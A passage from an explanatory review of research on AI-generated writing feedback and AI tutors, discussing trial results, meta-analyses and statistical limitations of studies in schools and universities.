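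The researchers had GPT-5.4 classify the 2,988 sets of essays, feedback and opinions. Students found the feedback helpful in 57 percent of cases, had mixed views in 34 percent and found it unhelpful in 9 percent. The unhelpful share grew towards the end of the assignments. The share of students who described usable suggestions or a clear next step fell from 67 percent on the first assignment to 43 percent on the last. The share who complained that the chatbot had misread the essay or the task peaked at 19 percent on the twelfth.

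After the fourth assignment, the chatbot was instructed to refer more closely to the essay. Its feedback became more specific and students complained less that it was generic, but their opinions of it kept falling. Karjus and colleagues suggest that students became more discerning, but acknowledge that they may just have been tired of the course or the task by December. The study also had no group that received human feedback, so it is unclear whether opinions of human feedback would have fallen too.

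Students who praised the feedback were no more likely to reflect deeply in their next essay, after the researchers adjusted for the depth of the current one. About 94 percent of the essays were descriptive, connecting the lecture to personal experience without seriously considering other points of view.

The assignment gave students little reason to do more, since they didn't have to revise, the scoring guide didn't reward depth, and 70 percent of the submissions got full marks. A growing share of the essays were probably AI-generated, which makes opinions of the feedback hard to interpret.

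### School trials and the next essay

A German trial tested whether the benefit lasts beyond the revised draft. In *Using LLMs to bring evidence-based feedback into the classroom*, Meyer, Jansen and colleagues (2024) had 459 secondary students write an argumentative essay in English, their second language. One randomly chosen group revised it with comments from GPT-3.5-turbo, an early ChatGPT model, while the others were only told to revise.

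The comments raised the revisions' automated scores by 0.19 standard deviations. They had larger effects on motivation (0.36) and positive emotions (0.34). *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026) reports that students also rated the comments 1.19 standard deviations more useful than the bare instruction. Students' ratings were therefore a poor guide to how much the feedback improved the text.

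All the students then wrote on a second topic. According to The Hechinger Report, which interviewed Meyer, those who had received AI comments wrote no better than the others. This is to be expected after a single round of comments, and it doesn't rule out a small benefit. If the true effect on the new essay were 0.1, a trial of this size would detect it only about one time in five. Meyer doesn't know how many rounds it would take to improve a student's writing more permanently, or whether students would keep using the feedback for that long.

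The later school studies don't settle this:

- Jansen, Pünjer and colleagues (2026), in *AI feedback effects on argumentative writing*, compared AI feedback with prompts that asked students to assess their own work, in an experiment with 801 secondary students. AI feedback helped most among weaker writers and the prompts among stronger ones. But students had this help for the second text they wrote, so the experiment doesn't test whether they could do without it.
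- Zhu, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI-Generated Feedback to Improve Critical Thinking and Writing Proficiency*, gave 260 Chinese sixth graders AI feedback on seven essays over three months. Overall scores on a questionnaire about critical thinking barely changed, with an effect of 0.05. Two of its seven parts improved and one got worse. There was no comparison group, so even the improvements might have happened anyway.
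- *AI-Assisted Writing Feedback for Enhancing Secondary Students’ Writing Skills* compared AI feedback with a teacher's among 60 Turkish high school students learning English. After eight weeks, the AI group averaged 82.3 on a final writing test and the other group 75.1.

The Turkish result is the most favorable, but with about 30 students in each group, a difference had to be around 0.7 standard deviations to reach the reported significance level of 0.01. An advantage that large over a teacher after eight weeks would be extraordinary. As with the small studies of older software, the estimate is probably too high, even if the AI feedback was better.

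University trials have had favorable results too. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* describes a 2025 trial of 150 Chinese students. Those who received ChatGPT feedback got significantly higher writing scores than a group using older AWE software and a control group. This trial was also small, so the advantage may be exaggerated. In another trial, of 259 university students, AI feedback had a stronger effect on organization than on content.

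Pooling the studies doesn't yet give a clear answer. Scherer, Graham and Busse's average of 0.36, mentioned earlier, comes from 33 studies of old and new tools published up to the end of 2024. Scherer and colleagues found significant effects for Grammarly and for Pigai, a Chinese AWE program, but not for ChatGPT. The differences between tools weren't significant either, so these results don't show that ChatGPT is worse. There was also little transfer to new writing tasks.

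### AI feedback compared with human feedback

The most widely quoted evidence on whether AI comments are as good as a teacher's is *How does artificial intelligence compare to human feedback?*, a meta-analysis by Kaliisa, Misiejuk and colleagues (2025) in *Educational Psychology*. It covers 41 studies with 4,813 students and finds an average effect of 0.25 in favor of AI. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from −0.11 to 0.60, which includes zero, so the difference isn't statistically significant. The meta-analysis concludes that AI feedback is "potentially as effective as human feedback".

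Only 11 of the 41 articles contributed to the 0.25 estimate, and most of the evidence is about older technology. The researchers searched for studies in January 2024, little more than a year after ChatGPT appeared. They classified 20 of the 41 articles as testing rule-based programs, such as Pigai, Grammarly and MY Access!, and only five as testing generative AI. The meta-analysis therefore provides little evidence about whether a current chatbot is as good as a teacher.

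The conclusion would be too strong even if all the studies had used generative AI. A nonsignificant result means that the data are compatible with no difference, but they may also be compatible with a large one. If teachers' comments are really better by half a standard deviation, a study comparing 20 students who get them with 20 who get AI comments will find no significant difference about two times in three, and it would be wrong to report those results as "AI is as good as a teacher."

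To show equivalence, researchers have to decide beforehand what difference would be too small to matter, then show that the whole confidence interval, usually the 90 percent interval, lies within that margin. With a margin of −0.2 to 0.2, the result here does not show equivalence, because the 90 percent interval calculated from the published figures runs from roughly −0.05 to 0.55.

These studies do not establish "no difference", because AI feedback might be considerably better. On average, though, they make it unlikely that students with automated feedback did worse by more than about a tenth of a standard deviation. That is more useful to know than "no difference", but it depends on the quality of the studies.

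The average may also hide large differences between settings. The prediction interval runs from −0.87 to 1.37, so in a new study either kind of feedback could be far better. When the researchers removed two outlying studies, the average fell to 0.19 but became statistically significant, with a confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.36. Because the conclusion depends on whether those two studies are included, it is weak evidence in either direction.

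A separate analysis of 14 articles looked at how much students improved from before to after the feedback. The average difference was 0.36 in favor of AI, with an even wider interval, from −0.37 to 1.1. Students improved more with AI feedback than with teachers' feedback, by 0.72, but less than with other students' feedback, by 0.82. Kaliisa and colleagues interpret this as an advantage of teachers over classmates, but positive numbers in their analysis favor AI, so the results suggest the opposite. Classmates are unlikely to give much better feedback than teachers, so the gap is more likely due to other differences between the studies.

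A trial that directly compared AI comments with teachers' comments could test whether they are equally good for one kind of writing. If they were, researchers would need about 430 students in each group to have an 80 percent chance of showing that their effects differ by less than 0.2 standard deviations. They would need more if they assigned whole classes to each group rather than individual students.

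## AI tutors that can also do the student's work

The older tools could score an essay and comment on it, but they couldn't write it. A student who asks a generative AI tutor about a weak conclusion may get an explanation, a hint or a finished paragraph, depending on the request and the tutor's setup.

A good essay is weaker evidence that a student can write well when an AI tutor could have written it. Suppose one student's unaided essays start at 60 points and improve by 2 points each time, so the tenth gets 78. Another student submits ten AI-written essays, each worth 80, and still writes at 60 without help. A teacher who sees only the submitted work would rank the second student higher all term. Researchers studying older software could also mistake a better text for a better writer, but the error can be much larger when the software can write the whole text.

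### Essays with ChatGPT

In *Beware of Metacognitive Laziness*, Fan, Tang and colleagues (2024) gave 117 university students two hours to read background material and write an essay about education in 2035. The students wrote in English, their second language, and then had an hour to revise. The researchers randomly assigned each student a ChatGPT-4 chatbot, an online chat with a human writing expert, a set of automated checking tools, or no help. They restricted the chatbot to giving advice so that it would not simply generate an essay.

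The ChatGPT group's essays improved by about 2 points more than the essays in each of the other groups. Judging from the published intervals, the advantage over students with no help was roughly 0.7 standard deviations. Students who could consult the human expert improved no more than students who worked alone.

Within a day, the students took a ten-question test on AI in education, the subject of some of their reading, and another on AI in healthcare. The four groups did not differ significantly in what they had learned or how well they applied it to healthcare. But with about 30 students per group, a difference had to reach around 0.65 standard deviations to be significant, so the experiment could easily have missed a useful gain or a real loss. The healthcare test also measured transfer of knowledge rather than writing skill, and no student wrote a second essay without help.

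Fan and colleagues warn of "metacognitive laziness", in which students leave the AI to monitor and judge their work. In their study, students with ChatGPT went back and forth between the chatbot and their essays, while students without help returned more to the reading. But the ChatGPT group planned and monitored their work about as often as the group without help, and checked the instructions more often. *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI* (2026) suggests that delegating such tasks may also reduce intrinsic motivation, but Fan and colleagues found no significant difference in motivation.

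In a later experiment, students did write again without AI. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 students at an American college up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay of about 500 words. About half, chosen at random, could use AI. A week later, nearly all the students returned to write another essay on the same topic, without AI or any other sources.

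| Outcome | Effect of access to AI (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| First essay, with AI available to one group | 0.34 |
| Test straight afterwards, without AI | 0.28 |
| Second essay a week later, without AI | 0.24 |
| Test a week later, without AI | 0.21 |

Here the students with AI handed in better essays and also seem to have learned more. The gain on the first test is probably inflated, because students with access to AI broke the test rules more often. Leaving out those who admitted it reduces the effect to 0.15. Nobody broke the rules on the second test, a week later, but its result was only marginally significant (p = 0.068).

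The result for the second essay is also less certain than the table suggests. In a Stanford University review from November 2026, Walker, Fesler and colleagues report that the unaided essays improved in style, clarity and relevance but not in overall quality. Their review covers papers up to June, and Contractor and Reyes revised theirs in October, so the review probably describes an earlier version. With about 100 students per group, a difference of 0.24 is close to the smallest the experiment could detect, and a modest change in the analysis could determine whether it is statistically significant.

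Even if the second essays were better, the students may not have become better writers. They wrote about gene editing both times, and people usually write better essays about a topic when they know more about it. Students with AI had also spent a smaller share of their time writing and a larger share reading and searching, which may be a good way to learn about the topic but gives less practice in writing.

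Contractor and Reyes also report that the benefit faded for students who mainly had AI write for them but lasted for those who used it as a tutor. This is what one would expect, but the evidence is very limited. Only 9 percent of the students who used AI, which is six or seven people, mainly had it write for them. They had also chosen to use it that way, so they may have been less interested in the topic from the start.

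The experiment gave everyone the same amount of time, but at home students can use AI to finish sooner. Walker and colleagues describe an experiment by Barcaui (2025) in which Brazilian business students who prepared a presentation with ChatGPT spent 3.2 hours on it, while those without AI spent 5.8. The ChatGPT group did worse on a surprise test 45 days later. The contrast between the two results suggests that AI is more likely to harm learning when students use it to save time.

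### Mathematics practice with an open chatbot

The best-known evidence of harm comes from mathematics. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, studied nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* describes the design. In the fall of 2023, students in about fifty classrooms had four 90-minute sessions of mathematics. Some practiced with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, some with a version that gave hints designed by teachers but withheld the answers, and some without AI. All of them then took a test on their own. KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* gives the results:

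| Help during practice | Practice problems solved, compared with no AI | Test score, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Open chatbot | 48% more | 17% lower |
| Tutor that gave only hints | 127% more | No difference |

The 17 percent is a relative difference, so if students without AI had averaged 60 points on the test, those who had used the open chatbot would have averaged about 50. An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, suggests that students used the chatbot as a "crutch" during practice.

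Students who used the hint-only tutor solved more than twice as many practice problems as students without AI, yet did no better on the test. Success during practice was a poor measure of learning even when the tutor didn't give away the answers.

The same thing could well happen in writing, since a student who pastes in a paragraph doesn't practice writing one. But the 17 percent figure doesn't carry over, because the mathematics test covered topics students had just practiced, whereas writing ability develops over years and across many topics. Students can also learn something by reading and imitating a good essay on their own subject, which is harder to do with the answer to an equation.

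Withholding the answer is harder in writing too. A tutor can explain how to isolate *x* without revealing its value, but the most useful comment on a vague sentence may be a clearer version of it. A tutor that never offers one may have little to add beyond "be more specific". Teachers also supplied the guidance for the Turkish tutor. That is practical for a set of problems with known solutions, but much less so for essays in which every student argues something different.

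### Three field trials in 2025 and 2026

The experiments so far lasted from an hour or two to a few sessions. Three larger trials, none focused on writing, tested AI tutors in regular courses and produced very different results.

The University of Maryland's provost wanted evidence before giving an AI assistant to all 40,000 students, according to *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026). In fall 2025, researchers randomly chose 15 of 30 instructors to add it to their courses, in subjects from English to biology. The assistant was based on GPT-4o and drew on course materials that the instructor chose. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues) reports results for 2,379 students. Final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower in sections with the assistant than in other sections of the same course. Participation in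 online course activities, such as quizzes and discussions, was 0.90 standard deviations lower.

It is hard to see how the assistant could have done this much damage, because hardly anyone used it. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, quotes the paper as saying that only about 15 percent of the students with access ever tried it, and that about 40 percent of those had a single session. If the assistant affected only its users, and use was equally low in the sections that the researchers compared, the average user's grade must have fallen by

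$$\frac{0.37}{0.15} \approx 2.5 \text{ standard deviations}$$

That isn't believable. Offering the assistant might have affected other students, for instance by making them feel freer to use ChatGPT. Chance differences between instructors may also explain part of the result, because instructors set both the grades and the online activities. Strict grading or a lack of quizzes in a course that offered the assistant would look like harm caused by AI. Across all courses, the estimated fall in grades was 0.29, with a p-value below 0.10 but apparently not below 0.05.

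Bartanen is right that we can learn little about AI tutoring from the trial. Only two instructors ended the term with the assistant in tutor mode, which guides students towards an answer. The others left it set to give answers directly. Nearly three quarters of students' requests were for information, explanations or solutions. Only 0.7 percent were for feedback on the student's own work, which is the use closest to what older writing software does.

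*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (November 2026) found the opposite. AI tools that instructors had designed for their own classes raised scores by 0.32 standard deviations (95 percent interval 0.06 to 0.59). The scores came mostly from supervised paper exams, which measure what students can do alone better than final grades do.

In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) tested Khanmigo, the AI tutor on the practice platform Khan Academy, in 18 Tennessee middle schools. They randomly assigned whole grades to use the platform and the tutor in daily remedial mathematics sessions for up to two years. Khanmigo asked guiding questions and withheld answers. The other grades had their usual remedial lessons, often with practice software that had no AI tutor.

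Mathematics scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year. Oreopoulos and Low estimate a gain of 0.14 for a full year of active participation. Khan Academy's founder, Sal Khan, emphasizes the higher figure in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*. It is a fair estimate for students who stay in the program, but it combines the effects of the tutor and the practice. Research on Khan Academy without the tutor implies similar gains per hour, so the tutor may have added nothing.

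Nearly every student tried Khanmigo, but the median student messaged it on only a third of practice days and in 17 percent of the exercise sessions that included a mistake. Most messages were bare answers or clicks on suggested prompts, and 14.5 percent contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that the tutor was ready for a keen student, but "most students don't use it that way". Teachers had struggled to fit MI Write into their lessons. The Tennessee schools provided the time for Khanmigo, but students still rarely asked it for help.

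In the Sierra Leone trial, teachers directed how students used the AI. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports on 1,763 students in 48 mathematics classrooms. *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (Ghahramani, 2026) gives the number of schools as 12. For eight weeks, teachers were to use Gemini's Guided Learning feature in half their lessons, for a total of 12 hours. They set the objectives, students worked with the AI in pairs, and the class discussed the material. Scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations (p = 0.029), which implies a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.03 to 0.49.

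Google's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* equates the gain of 0.26 standard deviations to 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress. That figure is large because typical progress there is slow: it works out to only 0.15 to 0.22 standard deviations a year. Google was also testing its own product. The comparison classes had standard lessons, so the effect includes the pair work, the prepared prompts and any other changes to the lessons.

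| Trial | Who directed the use | Use of the AI | Measure | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maryland | Mostly students | About 15% ever tried it | Final grades | −0.37 |
| Tennessee | Teachers ran the sessions, students decided when to ask the tutor | Median student used it on a third of practice days | District mathematics test | 0.06 to 0.08 a year |
| Sierra Leone | Teachers | At least 69% of students used it | Mathematics test | 0.26 |

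The trial with the most teacher direction had the best result, and the one with the least had the worst. Three trials can't establish that teacher direction was the reason, since they also differed in country, students' age, length and comparison group. Teacher direction explains how much students used the AI better than it explains how much they learned. Another study that Barshay describes gives this explanation some support. Teachers in Arizona assigned problems on Goblins, a mathematics site with an AI tutor, and half of about 6,000 middle school students solved at least two a week. Those students had somewhat higher test scores, but they may just have been more motivated.

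### The Stanford review

Walker and colleagues searched a collection of 1,686 papers on AI in education and found 52 that could credibly test cause and effect. Many of the rest, such as descriptive studies and literature reviews, were not designed to do so. The 52 could be an undercount, since a language model did the first screening and may have rejected some good studies.

The review distinguishes between using AI to produce work and using it to support learning. Producing work with AI can reduce learning. Using it to support learning has had better but inconsistent results, and the studies don't show whether the gains last. The distinction is sensible, but it doesn't always separate good uses from bad ones, because a student who asks for an improved paragraph and studies the changes is using AI both to produce work and to learn.

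Much of the evidence is about university students, and the newer studies mostly concern science and computing. Few studies measured writing. The largest that did, by Ferman and colleagues (2021), tested pre-ChatGPT automated feedback with about 19,000 Brazilian students. Their essay scores rose, and adding human graders didn't raise them further. Two studies of Coursemojo, an AI program that asks sixth graders questions about their reading and writing, found that its users scored higher on state English tests in Tennessee and Texas. The researchers compared users with similar students instead of assigning the program at random, and in Texas a second test showed no significant difference.

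### Keeping the work with the student

Developers can try to prevent harm by limiting the help a tutor gives. The Turkish experiment is the best argument for giving only hints, since students with the restricted tutor avoided the losses seen among those with the open chatbot. But they only did as well as students without AI, and the Tennessee trial suggests that many students won't bother to use a tutor that answers with questions.

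Giving students the answer can even help them more than giving hints. Walker and colleagues describe an experiment by Cao and colleagues (2026) with 199 American college students. Those who immediately got the correct answer and an explanation as feedback on practice tasks scored higher on a later test than those who first got encouragement and hints. Timing is one possible reason for the conflict with the Turkish result, because an answer given before a student has tried the task can replace the attempt instead of correcting a mistake in it.

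This would favor requiring a first draft before the AI becomes available. The direct evidence for such a rule is mixed:

- Singh and colleagues (2026) had 97 graduate students write hints for fixing faulty computer code. Students who had to submit their own before seeing the AI's ended up with better ones, but did not score significantly higher on the final test.
- Fischer and colleagues (2025) gave 334 German university students 25 minutes to study economics. Locking the AI tutor for the first 10 minutes made results worse. Students with unrestricted access scored 0.21 standard deviations higher, according to *How Unrestricted AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning*.
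- Kreijkes and colleagues (2026) had 344 English teenagers study two texts. Those who took notes, with or without a chatbot, understood and remembered more than those who used only the chatbot.

The lock in the German experiment isn't a good test of a required draft, because students didn't have to produce anything while they waited and lost 40 percent of their time with the tutor. The notes are closer to a draft, since students had to put the material into their own words. In Fan and colleagues' experiment, everyone completed a draft before getting help, and the ChatGPT group still showed no clear advantage in knowledge. But no group had ChatGPT from the beginning, so the experiment can't show whether drafting first prevented a worse result.

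Another approach is to require students to succeed on their own before they move on. Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, tested an AI tutor with and without a rule that students had to get three mathematics problems right in a row. The tutor looked most useful with the rule, but the gain on a later test was only marginally significant and mostly limited to material the students had practiced. A writing teacher could similarly ask students to explain a new piece of evidence without help after the tutor has helped them explain one, although none of these experiments tested that.

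All these restrictions depend on students staying inside the restricted tool. Walker and colleagues describe a study of ALEKS, a mathematics platform, in which Rismanchian and colleagues (2026) compared plain-text problems, which students can easily paste into a chatbot, with problems that use graphs. After ChatGPT's release, older students spent less time on the text problems when nobody was supervising them. Under supervision, their odds of solving text problems later fell by about 25 percent relative to the graph problems. A student who would otherwise have had a 70 percent chance of a correct answer would have about a 64 percent chance. A hint-only writing tutor has the same weakness, because a student who wants a finished paragraph can get one from another chatbot. If a school wants the first draft to be the student's own, the safest place to write it is in class.
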